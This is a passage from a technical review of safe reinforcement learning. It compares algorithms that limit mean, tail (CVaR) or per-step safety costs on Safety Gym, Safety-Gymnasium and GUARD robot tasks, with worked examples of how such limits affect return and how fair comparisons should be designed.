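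Tetteh and Fleming changed the risk level in a different algorithm, in which $\lambda$ stays fixed. On the Hopper velocity task, an agent that penalised the mean cost returned 1,246, and one that penalised CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ returned 877. Both agents had a CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ of 1.0 or less, well under the budget of 25, so meeting the tail limit didn't require the 30% drop in return. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were three training runs and the standard deviations were about 400 and 560. With $\lambda$ fixed, a smaller $\alpha$ also makes the penalty heavier, which may make an agent more cautious than any limit requires.

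They also reran Gaussian WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.1$ with a fixed $\lambda$ of 5. It returned 2,756 on HalfCheetah with no safety cost. On Ant it returned −683 with a CVaR of 4.5, while their SAC-Lagrangian agent returned 2,909 with a CVaR of 6.1. Both CVaRs were well within the budget of 25, so meeting the constraint did not require the lower return. On Hopper, the same $\lambda$ was too weak, and the CVaR reached 179.8. Adjusting $\lambda$ for each task, as they did for their own algorithm, might have helped on both Ant and Hopper.

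### Changing the risk level and the budget together

No published experiment seems to have varied $\alpha$ and $d$ together on Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) varies the risk level on a point-goal task, but plots the number of constraint violations against it, which doesn't show how much of a CVaR budget each agent used. CoSHRL's tests come closest to a joint sweep, varying $\alpha$ at a limit of 10 and, separately, comparing limits of 4, 7 and 10 in the maze with fixed costs. Success stayed near 100% at all three limits. The two sets of tests use different costs, so they can't show whether a small $\alpha$ reduces return more when the limit is also small.

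There is a little evidence on whether a designer should lower $\alpha$ or the internal budget $d$. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian with internal budgets of 25, 10 and 5, and looked for the highest return among agents with a CVaR of at most 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$. On HalfCheetah, the best return was 1,693, at a budget of 10, compared with 2,756 for WCSAC, so lowering $\alpha$ preserved much more return than lowering $d$. On Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian with a budget of 5 met the limit with a return of 1,000, whereas WCSAC had about the same return but exceeded the limit. The SAC-Lagrangian figures come from one training run each, and the algorithms also differ in how they set $\lambda$.

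A joint sweep of $\alpha$ and the budget would be especially useful on the navigation tasks, where small budgets already reduce return substantially without risk aversion. If a lower $\alpha$ mainly acts as a smaller budget, it should reduce return slightly at large budgets and severely near a budget of 10. If the loss comes mainly from poor CVaR estimates, it should appear at large budgets too. Experiments at a single budget can't distinguish these explanations.

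## Comparisons between algorithms that limit tail risk

In several papers, an agent with a tail limit earned at least as much return as an agent with an average-cost limit. A tail limit is stricter than an average-cost limit with the same budget, so it cannot raise the best achievable return. The two agents must therefore have differed in how close each came to the best return its own limit allowed.

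Suppose the best return on a task is 20 under an expected-cost constraint and 15 under a CVaR constraint with the same budget, a loss of 25%. Under either constraint, an old algorithm reaches 60% of the best return and a new one reaches 90%. If a paper pairs the old algorithm with the expected-cost constraint and the new one with the CVaR constraint, the returns are 12 and 13.5, and risk aversion appears to raise return by 12.5%. Measuring the 25% loss requires training the same algorithm under both constraints, which gives returns of 18 and 13.5 for the new one.

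### Trust-region methods

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* comes close to that design because it tests two related trust-region optimisers, each with a mean limit and a tail limit. Trust-region methods let each update move the policy only a short distance.

WCSAC carries its multiplier $\lambda$ from one update to the next, so violations early in training can keep the penalty high long afterwards. A trust-region method instead predicts, at every update, how small changes to the policy would affect the return and the safety cost. It then takes the step that gains the most return while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. If no such step exists, it ignores reward for that update and reduces the cost. CPO constrains the mean cost, while TRC (trust region CVaR) constrains the CVaR given by the Gaussian formula. TRC calculates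 the variance from estimates of the means of the discounted cost and its square. Because it uses the Gaussian formula, it shares the Gaussian critic's weakness with long tails.

TRC learns only from data collected by its current policy, while off-policy TRC also reuses stored steps from older policies. Off-policy TRC weights each stored action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it than the older policy was. It also makes smaller updates as the policy moves away from the stored data, where its predictions are less reliable. At $\alpha = 1$, off-policy TRC becomes an off-policy version of CPO.

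The experiments used a risk level of $\alpha = 0.125$ for the tail limit, a limit of 0.025 per step and five training runs per agent. At this risk level, the CVaR formula adds 1.65 standard deviations to the mean, so if costs are Gaussian, the CVaR limit is the same as a chance constraint that lets 5% of episodes exceed the budget.

The two off-policy agents had similar scores, and both had higher scores and fewer violations than the other agents on every task. The optimiser therefore mattered more than the risk level. The tail limit reduced total violations during training on HalfCheetah, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. It made little difference on Walker2d and DoggoGoal1, where unstable robots made the limit hard to meet.

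The score is the return divided by one plus the number of violations, so agents with similar scores can have different returns. A return of 14 with no violations scores the same as a return of 28 with one violation. The tail-limited agent could therefore have given up a lot of return and still matched the risk-neutral agent's score. When the paper varied $\alpha$ on PointGoal1, the less risk-averse agents had higher returns and more violations.

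On HalfCheetah, the tail-limited agent may have lost more return than the safety limit required. The safety cost penalises tilting the body by more than about 45 degrees, not running fast, and even an unconstrained agent's violations fell to zero as it learned, so the limit probably required little loss of return. Yet the risk-neutral agent scored higher than the tail-limited one. The paper concludes that CVaR constraints make learning harder on tasks with stable dynamics.

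The limit of 0.025 per step is numerically equal to the usual 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, but it is stricter on the navigation tasks because the paper replaced the 0/1 cost with a smooth one that rises as the robot approaches an obstacle. A robot 0.5 units from the nearest obstacle has a cost of 0.047 per step, almost twice the limit, although the paper counts a violation only within 0.2 units. On PointGoal1, off-policy TRC had a return of 14.6 and about 0.7 counted violations per 1,000 steps.

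That return also depends on settings unrelated to safety. With the risk level and budget unchanged, using 2,000 stored steps per update instead of 5,000 raised the return by 17% to 17.1 and raised violations to 2.4 per 1,000 steps. A choice like this could easily account for a 17% difference between two published algorithms.

The paper also tested agents on a real wheeled robot, Jackal. It excluded WCSAC and CPPO, a PPO-based method by Ying and colleagues, because their agents had stayed motionless in simulation. CPO had a failure, defined as coming within 0.2 metres of an obstacle, while TRC and off-policy TRC had none. The paper infers that preventing failures requires a risk measure, but each evaluation covered only ten episodes. An agent that fails in a quarter of episodes still has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a failure.

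SDAC, Kim and colleagues' algorithm for several constraints, is also a trust-region method. When an agent has several limits, any of them or their combination could lower its return, so comparing total returns wouldn't show how much a single tail limit lowers it.

### Tail limits on individual steps

Lee and colleagues constrain a broad family of risk measures, the optimized certainty equivalents. For a loss $Z$, these have the form

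$$\rho(Z) = \min_t \big\{\, t + E[\,g(Z - t)\,] \,\big\},$$

where the designer chooses the function $g$. If $g(x) = x$, the result is the mean. If $g(x) = \max(x, 0)/\alpha$, it is CVaR. Other choices of $g$ penalise large losses more or less steeply.

Here $Z$ is the cost of a single step, so a tail limit can reduce to an ordinary expected-cost constraint with a smaller budget. Suppose a share $p$ of an agent's steps are unsafe, each with a cost of 1, the other steps cost nothing, and $p$ is smaller than $\alpha$. The worst share $\alpha$ of steps then includes every unsafe step, so the per-step CVaR is $p/\alpha$. Limiting it to $c$ is the same as limiting the expected cost per step, $p$, to $\alpha c$. Ignoring discounting, an agent with 20 unsafe steps in every episode has the same per-step CVaR as one with 200 in a tenth of its episodes and none in the rest.

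Lee and colleagues used a risk level $\alpha$ of 0.3 and a limit $c$ of 0 in their navigation experiments. Since $\alpha c$ is then 0 for any $\alpha$, the risk level doesn't affect which policies the constraint allows. The table compares their agents with unconstrained PPO, using the Point robot at level 1. Safety costs are in brackets.

| Task | Unconstrained PPO | Limit of 0 | Change in return |
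|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 24.29 (150.8) | 2.58 (0) | −89% |
| Circle | 60.18 (206.7) | 39.19 (0) | −35% |
| Goal | 21.89 (45.1) | 13.56 (0) | −38% |
| Push | 0.93 (38.5) | 2.42 (0) | +160% |

These changes measure the effect of banning unsafe steps, not of switching from a mean limit to a tail limit. The comparison doesn't include an agent with an expected-cost constraint, though such a constraint with a limit of 0 would have allowed the same policies.

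The Push result shows how a weak baseline can hide a loss of return. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraint guided the agent towards better behaviour, and it may have done so during training. But PPO could also have learned the constrained agent's policy, so PPO fell at least 1.49 short of the best unconstrained return.

The zero costs are impressive, but the task was easier than the standard one. Episodes lasted 500 steps and started from the same state each time, with a little random noise in the agent's actions. Lee and colleagues contrast their zero costs with Ji and colleagues' results for other PPO-based algorithms, none of which reached zero. Those algorithms had a cost budget of 25, so they were not trained to reach zero.

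A per-step tail limit is more meaningful in velocity tasks, where Lee and colleagues constrained the speed itself instead of a 0/1 cost. At a risk level of 0.3, the average speed over the fastest 30% of steps must stay within the speed limit, though some individual steps can still exceed it. In training, $t$ settled (apart from a change of sign) near the speed that 30% of steps exceeded, as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues again compared their agent only with unconstrained PPO, not with an agent whose average speed is limited.

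### A CVaR version of PPO that beat PPO-Lagrangian

The clearest contrary case is *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), in which Hoang, Mai and Varakantham built a version of PPO with a CVaR constraint at $\alpha = 0.5$ and tested it on two tasks. This version had a higher return and a lower mean cost than PPO-Lagrangian. They plot learning curves for return and mean cost but give no figures for tail cost. Their main experiments used a cost limit of 18 and six training runs.

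PPO-CVaR had a higher return and a lower mean cost than PPO-Lagrangian, so PPO-Lagrangian must have missed a better policy that its own constraint allowed. At least some of PPO-Lagrangian's loss in return was therefore avoidable. The CVaR constraint may still have reduced return, since a better-trained risk-neutral agent might have achieved a higher return than both.

WCSAC did poorly in the same experiment. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, a CVaR constraint would appear to greatly reduce return when WCSAC is used but raise it when PPO-CVaR is used. WCSAC also had low scores in the off-policy TRC experiments, but in McCarthy and colleagues' tests on PointGoal1 its return was only 4% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's. Because its results vary so much, outperforming WCSAC is weak evidence that an algorithm is good unless WCSAC's settings suit the task.

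Hoang and colleagues' main algorithm, SIM, earned even more than PPO-CVaR at the same mean cost. SIM labels a complete episode good if its return is high and its cost is within the limit, and bad if its return is low or its cost exceeds the limit. A classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart, and the policy learns to imitate the good episodes and avoid the bad ones.

For the CVaR version, an episode with cost $C$ counts as good only if

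$$C + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma \le d,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of cost across the collected episodes. With $d = 18$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 10$, a good episode can have a cost of at most 10. A CVaR limit of 18 would allow some episodes to cost much more, provided that others in the worst half cost less. If the policy imitated only good episodes perfectly, it would be safer than the limit requires.

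SIM also has a head start because it begins with a policy that PPO-Lagrangian has already trained at a looser limit of 28, which gives it more high-return episodes to learn from. In the expected-cost experiments, SIM's final return was lower when this initial training lasted 10 or 20 million steps rather than 30 million, but SIM still beat PPO-Lagrangian trained at the stricter limit. A fairer baseline would start PPO-Lagrangian from the same policy, lower the limit to 18, and use the same total number of training steps as SIM.

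### State augmentation and a different tail limit

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* gives the agent a running total of its cost in the episode. The paper's algorithm, Safe SAC, subtracts a penalty from the reward only after the total passes the limit. It lowers the penalty weight by 5%, down to a minimum, when every recent episode has stayed within the limit.

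On a simulated highway task in which a car has to merge with traffic, Safe SAC did slightly better than WCSAC on both reward and mean cost, averaged over five runs. The paper's conclusion describes the two algorithms' performance as similar.

The algorithms also had different constraints. What the paper calls a CVaR constraint limits the expected excess, $E[\max(C - d, 0)]$, to some value $b$. By the formula for CVaR, this guarantees only that

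$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d + \frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

The ten example episodes from earlier have an expected excess of 8.5 over a budget of 25. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound is 25 + 8.5/0.1 = 110, which equals their actual CVaR. The bound guarantees a CVaR of 25 only if the expected excess is zero. The designer also does not choose $b$ directly, because $b$ depends on the penalty weight.

Knowing the accumulated cost could help Safe SAC, since an agent without that information may have to give up more return to meet a tail limit. Giving WCSAC the same information would separate this benefit from the effects of the different penalty.

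### Weighting the whole distribution

CVaR gives equal weight to the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes and ignores the rest. A spectral risk measure can give every episode some weight, as long as worse episodes never get less weight than better ones. For cost, it has the form

$$\rho(C) = \int_0^1 w(u)\, q(u)\, du,$$

where $q(u)$ is the cost at quantile $u$, and the weights $w(u)$ never decrease and average 1. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is one such measure. For the ten example episodes, it gives (20 + 67.5)/2 = 43.75. A limit on this measure is stricter than a mean limit and looser than a CVaR limit with the same budget, and improvements in mild episodes still count towards meeting it.

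*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of weighting to reward. Its algorithm, CRiSP, ranks the episodes in each batch by reward and gives the low-reward ones more weight in the policy update. At the main setting, an episode at the 10th percentile gets 3.6 times the weight of one at the 90th. The constraint still applies to average safety cost, which is limited to half that of an unconstrained agent.

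CRiSP earned more reward than FOCOPS and two versions of a Lagrangian method at the same mean cost in all six level 2 Safety Gym tasks tested, with five training runs each. It optimises a risk-averse objective under a limit on mean cost, so these results don't measure the return lost to a tail limit. But they show that emphasising bad outcomes can help training enough to raise the average return.

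Markowitz and colleagues' unconstrained experiments isolate the effect of the weighting better than the constrained comparison, because the agents differed only in how they weighted episodes. In the constrained comparison, CRiSP also limited the size of updates with a different rule from PPO's, and Markowitz and colleagues found that this rule improved results by itself. In the unconstrained experiments, each unsafe event carried a fixed penalty, and agents that emphasised poor episodes had a higher total reward and a lower cost than risk-neutral ones.

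They suggest that the weighting keeps the agent's actions more varied, so it explores more and settles less quickly on a poor policy. This can't be the whole explanation, because FOCOPS had even more varied actions and earned less reward. They also suggest that the agent keeps working on the situations it handles worst. A stronger weighting brought the cost down to its target sooner but eventually reduced the reward.

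PPO-CVaR might benefit similarly, since its constraint also gives more weight to bad episodes, but Hoang and colleagues didn't test this. If it does benefit, a mild tail limit could improve training by more than it lowers the best achievable return, while a severe limit would lower return overall.

### Estimating tail costs from few episodes

Well-matched agents can appear to have different tail costs if a study evaluates them on too few episodes. Suppose an agent has 200 unsafe steps in 5% of its episodes and 10 in the rest. Its mean cost is 19.5, and its true CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 105.

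With ten test episodes, the estimate of CVaR is the highest cost among them. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten is a bad episode, in which case the estimate is 10. Otherwise it is 200. Two copies of the same agent would get very different estimates almost half the time.

With 300 test episodes, the number Yang and colleagues used for each agent in their 2021 paper, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 24. With 1,000 episodes, it would still be about 13, more than half of a typical budget of 25. Measuring a tail limit at $\alpha = 0.1$ can therefore take thousands of episodes for each trained policy. Collecting them takes little compute compared with tens of millions of training steps.

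More test episodes don't remove the variation between training runs. If the standard deviation of final returns across runs is 15% of the mean, a study needs about 35 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% loss in return at the 5% significance level. The comparisons above with a reported number of runs used five or six.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would train each optimiser with both kinds of limit, as the off-policy TRC study does, and keep everything else the same. That includes the starting policy, the number of training steps, the information the agent receives and how it estimates future cost. The task must also match, including its episode length, random layouts and cost signal.

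Both agents also need equal tuning. A researcher who tries 20 settings for a new algorithm and copies the baseline's settings from another paper gives the new algorithm an advantage. The best settings may differ between risk levels, so each level needs the same number of tuning trials.

The comparison needs a risk level strict enough to separate a CVaR limit from a mean limit. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the two are almost the same, so even a perfect algorithm might lose almost no return. Testing $\alpha = 0.5$ and $0.1$ as well would show whether the loss grows as the risk level gets stricter, and testing several budgets would show whether it depends on how tight the limit is.

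Each agent should meet its own limit on undiscounted cost over complete test episodes. If a baseline exceeds its budget, its return is too high to serve as a reference. If the tail-limited agent exceeds its CVaR limit, the measured loss of return may be too small. A useful results table would give both agents' return, mean cost and CVaR at every risk level tested, as Yang and colleagues' StaticEnv table does.

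To help designers choose between methods, a comparison could also include an agent with an expected-cost constraint whose budget is low enough to give the same CVaR as the tail-limited agent. If the tail-limited agent gets a higher return at equal CVaR, constraining the tail directly is the better way to reduce it. If the returns are equal, lowering the expected-cost budget would work just as well, without having to estimate the tail during training.

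## Tests of constraints that apply at every step

An agent with an episode budget can save it for later steps. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, a robot that has avoided hazards for 900 steps can still drive through one for 25 steps to reach another goal. A state-wise constraint would count those 25 steps as 25 violations regardless of the robot's earlier behavior, so the robot has to go around the hazard every time.

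Most state-wise experiments set the limit at zero, where expected-cost, CVaR and state-wise constraints are equivalent. These experiments can therefore show which training method works best, but not whether a per-step limit reduces return more than an episode budget does.

### When zero is out of reach

Lee and colleagues' agents reached exactly zero cost, but every episode started from the same state. With random starts, a legged robot can begin next to a hazard and stumble into it before finding its balance. A moving obstacle can trap a robot, and a robot can't avoid a hazard that its sensors miss. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, call strict per-step safety impractical in random environments, because the cost of each step is a random variable that may have no upper bound.

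If no policy can reach zero cost, a Lagrangian method has no feasible policy to converge to. The measured cost is never below the limit of zero, so the multiplier $\lambda$ never falls. With a step size of 0.005, a mean cost of 5 adds 5 to $\lambda$ over 200 updates. The reward has less and less influence on the policy as training continues, and a robot that can lower its cost by standing still will eventually tend to do so. Its final return then depends partly on when training stops.

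Trust-region methods such as CPO have a similar problem. If zero cost is unreachable and their predictions are accurate, no update can bring the cost within the limit, so every update ignores reward.

### Limiting the largest violation

An episode of 1,000 steps has 1,000 per-step limits, which are too many to handle separately. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace them with a single limit on the largest cost in the episode. Their algorithm, SCPO, keeps a record $M_t$ of the largest cost so far, adds it to the state, and counts only increases in it:

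$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\ 0).$$

If the first five steps cost 0, 0.1, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2, SCPO counts 0, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0. These add up to 0.3, the largest of the five costs. Because the result is an ordinary sum, SCPO can limit its expected value with the same kind of update that CPO uses for total cost.

If safe steps have a cost of 0 and unsafe steps a cost of 1, the largest cost is 1 in every episode that contains an unsafe step. Its expected value is therefore the share of such episodes, 0.8 for the ten example episodes. A limit of 0.1 would be a chance constraint with a budget of 0, allowing unsafe steps in at most a tenth of episodes. However, only the first unsafe step in an episode would matter, so an episode with 110 unsafe steps would count the same as one with 5. SCPO's hazard tasks instead set the cost to how far the robot is inside the hazard, so going deeper raises the largest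 cost but staying longer doesn't.

Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO on 14 combinations of robot and obstacles, with a target cost of 0 and two training runs per agent. PCPO, one of the baselines, updates the policy for reward, then projects it back towards the constraint. The table shows results for a four-legged Ant robot with eight hazards and a Point robot with eight pillars. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

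| Method | Ant: return | Episode cost | Cost rate | Point: return | Episode cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, unconstrained | 2.620 | 0.187 | 0.0084 | 2.610 | 3.481 | 0.0212 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.634 | 0.167 | 0.0058 | 2.616 | 0.663 | 0.0129 |
| CPO | 2.610 | 0.133 | 0.0066 | 2.644 | 0.566 | 0.0166 |
| PCPO | 2.628 | 0.105 | 0.0059 | 2.570 | 6.625 | 0.0219 |
| SCPO | 2.587 | 0.033 | 0.0021 | 2.416 | 0.259 | 0.0024 |

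SCPO had a lower episode cost than CPO, PCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian in all 14 combinations. Its return averaged 2.53, about 1% below CPO's 2.56.

This small difference is weak evidence of how much return is lost to caution, because the episode ends when the robot reaches its goal. As on PointGoal1, a detour takes extra time but doesn't reduce the progress reward. Here there are also no further goals to miss, so a robot that reaches its goal in 900 steps earns as much as one that does so in 90.

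SCPO's agents seem to have lost time. With a Humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost rate but a higher episode cost than several other methods. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher episode cost to the robot's more cautious routes, which added steps to its episodes. On a task with a series of goals, taking longer to reach each one would reduce the return.

In the pillar tasks, zero cost becomes harder to reach as obstacles are added. Each step in contact with a pillar has a cost of 1. SCPO's episode cost was 0.004 with one pillar, or one contact step in 250 episodes. It was 0.006 with four pillars and 0.26 with eight. SCPO's largest loss of return, 7% compared with TRPO, was also on the eight-pillar task. That loss could be partly due to chance, because each agent had only two runs.

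Two further experiments changed the training method without changing the target. Increasing TRPO-Lagrangian's penalty lowered its cost but made its reward rise much more slowly. The other experiment changed how SCPO trains its cost critic, which learns mostly from zeros because nothing counts after the largest violation. On a drone task, discarding some of these zeros raised the return and brought the cost close to zero. Without this correction, the agent therefore lost more return than the constraint required.

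### Adding a margin for variation

An average limit on the largest violation still allows occasional severe ones. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 algorithm, ASCPO, comes from the same group at Carnegie Mellon and adds a margin for variation. If $X$ is the largest cost in an episode, ASCPO requires

$$E[X] + k\,\mathrm{Var}[X] \le w,$$

where $w$ is the limit and $k$, the probability factor, sets the margin. By a standard inequality, at least a share $1 - 1/(k^2\,\mathrm{Var}[X] + 1)$ of episodes then stay within $w$.

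Suppose $X$ has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (variance 0.01). With $k = 10$, the left side is 0.15, and the inequality guarantees that at least half of episodes stay below that value. With $k = 30$, the left side is 0.35 and the guaranteed share is 90%. The same $k$ gives a weaker guarantee when the variance is smaller. With a variance of 0.001, $k = 30$ guarantees only 47%. The choice of units also matters. Measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the mean by 100 and the variance by 10,000. A given $k$ therefore can't be compared across tasks as a risk level $\alpha$ can.

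The experiments set the target $w = 0$. Neither the mean nor the variance can be negative, so the constraint requires both to be zero for any positive $k$. Raising $k$ therefore doesn't change which policies are allowed and can't lower the best achievable return, although it can change how training proceeds. The guarantee also doesn't fully apply to the trained agents, because the practical algorithm replaces some of the worst-case terms in the proof with averages or hand-tuned constants.

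ASCPO brought the average cost close to zero in the plotted tasks, faster than the other methods. The CVaR versions of TRPO and CPO also had limits of zero but did not get close, so ASCPO's policies came closer to meeting the CVaR constraints than the policies trained under them did. The CVaR methods fell short because of their training, not the form of their constraint.

Zhao and colleagues summarised 19 tasks by averaging three ratios: the agent's return divided by TRPO's, TRPO's episode cost divided by the agent's, and TRPO's cost rate divided by the agent's. ASCPO scored far above every other method, but return barely affects this score when costs are small. For example, SCPO's results with one pillar would score 27.4, and an agent with the same costs and no return would score 27.0.

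### GUARD's comparison of methods

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares seven constrained algorithms built on TRPO, with the same network sizes, a target cost of 0 and two training runs per agent. The goal moves each time the robot reaches it, so lost time reduces return. TRPO-FAC replaces the single Lagrange multiplier with a network that gives each state its own multiplier. The safety layer changes each action to the nearest one it predicts to be safe, without changing the policy's objective. The table gives returns with eight fixed hazards, and episode costs in brackets.

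| Robot | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-FAC | CPO | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2 (7.5) | 25.5 (2.5) | 27.0 (2.2) | 25.9 (3.2) | 19.1 (3.5) |
| Swimmer | 31.5 (11.4) | 19.6 (4.3) | 24.8 (7.8) | 26.6 (9.2) | 9.2 (4.4) |
| Ant | 59.4 (8.0) | 35.0 (2.8) | 48.3 (5.7) | 60.2 (8.1) | 24.1 (46.0) |
| Walker | 56.7 (9.8) | 33.8 (3.4) | 42.6 (4.4) | 51.9 (8.0) | 40.0 (12.7) |
| Hopper | 32.8 (7.3) | 24.2 (6.4) | 28.1 (6.3) | 27.3 (8.1) | 26.1 (8.9) |
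| Arm3 | 19.9 (23.9) | 6.1 (2.1) | 10.1 (3.3) | 16.3 (22.1) | 4.2 (0.5) |

No agent reached zero cost. With the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian removed two-thirds of TRPO's cost and lost only 3% of its return. It lost about 40% of the return with Ant and Walker, and 70% with Arm3, a robot arm with three joints. With Ant, CPO kept nearly all of TRPO's return but did not reduce its cost, much as in Safety Gym.

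Some of these losses were clearly avoidable. With a drone, PCPO's return was 75% lower than TRPO's, at a cost of 0.23. The safety layer had a slightly lower cost, 0.20, and more than twice PCPO's return. When the Ant robot had to push a ball to a goal, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1.16 at a cost of 1.6. An agent that ran TRPO in 17% of episodes and stood still in the rest would have the same cost and a return of about 2.3, assuming that standing still has no cost and no return.

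Moving obstacles increased the loss of return for some robots. GUARD's "ghosts" are hazards that slowly approach the robot, so standing still may not keep it safe. When ghosts replaced the fixed hazards, TRPO-Lagrangian's loss relative to TRPO rose from 26% to 55% with Hopper and from 41% to 52% with Ant. With Point, it fell from 3% to zero.

TRPO's return isn't always a good estimate of what is possible without a constraint. With Arm3 and ghosts, PCPO returned 126.4 at a cost of 10.2, while TRPO returned 94.7 at a cost of 35.7. GUARD's normalised scores cap every return at TRPO's level, so they don't show when another method returns more.

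### Learning which states are recoverable

The safety layer checks actions one at a time, yet it raised the episode cost from 8 to 46 with the Ant robot. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the layer's linear model of how actions affect cost, which is too simple for a robot with complicated movements. The layer also checks only one step ahead, but a robot speeding towards a hazard has to brake earlier, while every action still passes that check.

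Reachability methods address this by learning a function that predicts the worst cost still to come from each state:

$$F(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} c(s_t, a_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

If $F(s)$ is within the limit, the current policy can continue safely from $s$. At the start of an episode, $F(s)$ equals the sum of increases that SCPO computes. Zhao and colleagues prefer the sum because it lets them prove bounds on how much an update can raise the cost. They say nobody has proved such bounds for learned reachability functions.

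Knowing which states are recoverable should allow a higher return. A robot could pass close to a hazard at low speed, where it can still stop, and keep its distance only when moving fast. But the learned function can be too pessimistic, and then the robot avoids safe routes as well.

This may have happened to SAC-FPI, a method that learns which states are feasible and updates the policy differently inside and outside that region. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and found it too conservative on the harder ones, such as Button, which lowered its return.

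Günster and colleagues add a CVaR margin to a learned safety function, so an action is allowed only if the average of its worst predicted outcomes is acceptable. For a given learned function, the margin can only reduce the choice of actions, so any gain in return has to come from better training. They report that their method matched or beat existing ones in final performance. But their method also uses a model of the robot's dynamics, which most of the others lack, so the result doesn't show that the margin increases return.

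### Giving each state its own multiplier

With a single multiplier, a violation in one place raises the penalty everywhere, so a robot that keeps hitting hazards near its goals also becomes more cautious in open space. A separate multiplier for each state could limit the penalty to dangerous states.

In GUARD's nine tasks with fixed hazards, TRPO-FAC had a higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian for every robot except the drone. It also had a higher cost for seven of the nine robots, so part of the gain came from taking more risk. A fairer test is to compare TRPO-FAC with a mixture of TRPO-Lagrangian and unconstrained TRPO episodes that has the same average cost. For Walker, the mixture would return 37.6, and TRPO-FAC returned 42.6. For Ant, the mixture would return 48.6, and TRPO-FAC returned 48.3. TRPO-FAC beat the mixture, or had both a higher return and a lower cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, for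 five of the nine robots. Zhao and colleagues tuned the two methods separately, so tuning may explain some of these differences.

Multiplier networks are harder to train than single multipliers. Zhang and colleagues trace this to several problems on top of the usual overshoot:

- Raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it in nearby safe states, because a neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs.
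- As the policy changes, the network trains on different states and can forget penalties for places that are still dangerous.
- Gradient steps on the network's weights don't change each state's multiplier by the amount the theory calls for.

A robot can therefore learn to avoid a hazard, lose the penalty that kept it away, and then drive into the hazard again.

Their remedy has two parts. The first is an extra penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect at once, before the multiplier has had time to respond. The second is to calculate what each multiplier should be and train the network to match it. If $F(s)$ now stands for the discounted future cost from state $s$, the target is

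$$\lambda_{\text{new}}(s) = \max\big(\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\ 0\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the weight of the squared penalty. Training raises $\rho$ by 1% at a time while violations remain large, up to a maximum of 5. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that return and cost are well-behaved (concave and convex) functions of the policy, which is doubtful for neural networks.

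They also relaxed the limit on $F$ from 0 to 0.1 to keep the agents from becoming too conservative, but the new limit is still strict. With their discount of 1% per step, a single unsafe step that is certain to happen exceeds the limit unless it is at least 230 steps away. If unsafe steps were spread evenly, the limit would allow about one in 1,000, compared with 25 in 1,000 under the usual episode budget.

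No policy can meet this limit from a state inside a hazard, where the cost is already 1. Under the update rule, the multiplier for such a state keeps rising as long as training samples that state. The growing penalty strongly favors leaving the hazard quickly, but the network can also spread the penalty to safe states nearby.

Zhang and colleagues added their method to SAC and compared it with other SAC-based algorithms, using five training runs per task. On the Button tasks, SAC-Lagrangian severely exceeded the cost limit, while SAC with an ordinary multiplier network was overcautious and lost return. The new method had the best overall combination of return and cost. When they kept its squared penalty but trained the multiplier network with ordinary gradient steps, training oscillated more and the agents had lower return and higher cost. Both versions had the same constraint, so this loss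 of return was avoidable.

The size of the return loss remains unclear because the results are learning curves and scores rescaled on each task, and the comparison has no unconstrained agent. The multipliers look sensible. As the robot speeds up, they rise around obstacles, where it needs more room to brake, and fall inside them, because it will leave sooner.

### Per-step limits compared with episode budgets

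None of these experiments isolates how much more return an agent loses under a per-step limit than under an episode budget. CPO and SCPO are nearly the same algorithm with different kinds of limit, and so are TRPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-FAC. But both comparisons set the target at zero, where the best achievable return is the same under either kind of limit.

When the cost limit is positive, limiting expected cost from every starting state can reduce return more than limiting average cost across all layouts. Suppose that half of all layouts have a shortcut worth 3 extra reward at a cost of 4, and the other half have no hazards. If average cost must be at most 2, the agent can take the shortcut every time it appears, for an average gain of 1.5. If expected future cost must be at most 2 from every starting state, the agent can take the shortcut only half the time it appears, because it can't use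 the allowance left over from layouts without hazards. Its average gain falls to 0.75. Under either rule, the agent can never take the shortcut at a limit of 0 and can always take it at a limit of 4.

GUARD already has the algorithms needed to measure this difference. One could train TRPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, and TRPO-FAC with a limit of 2.5 on discounted future cost from every state, which allows about the same average rate of unsafe steps. Because the two algorithms also train their multipliers differently, the experiment would need a third agent that uses TRPO-FAC's network but averages the constraint over all states. The difference in return between that agent and ordinary TRPO-FAC would be a much better estimate of the return lost to the per-step limit.

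## Experiments on why cautious agents stop exploring

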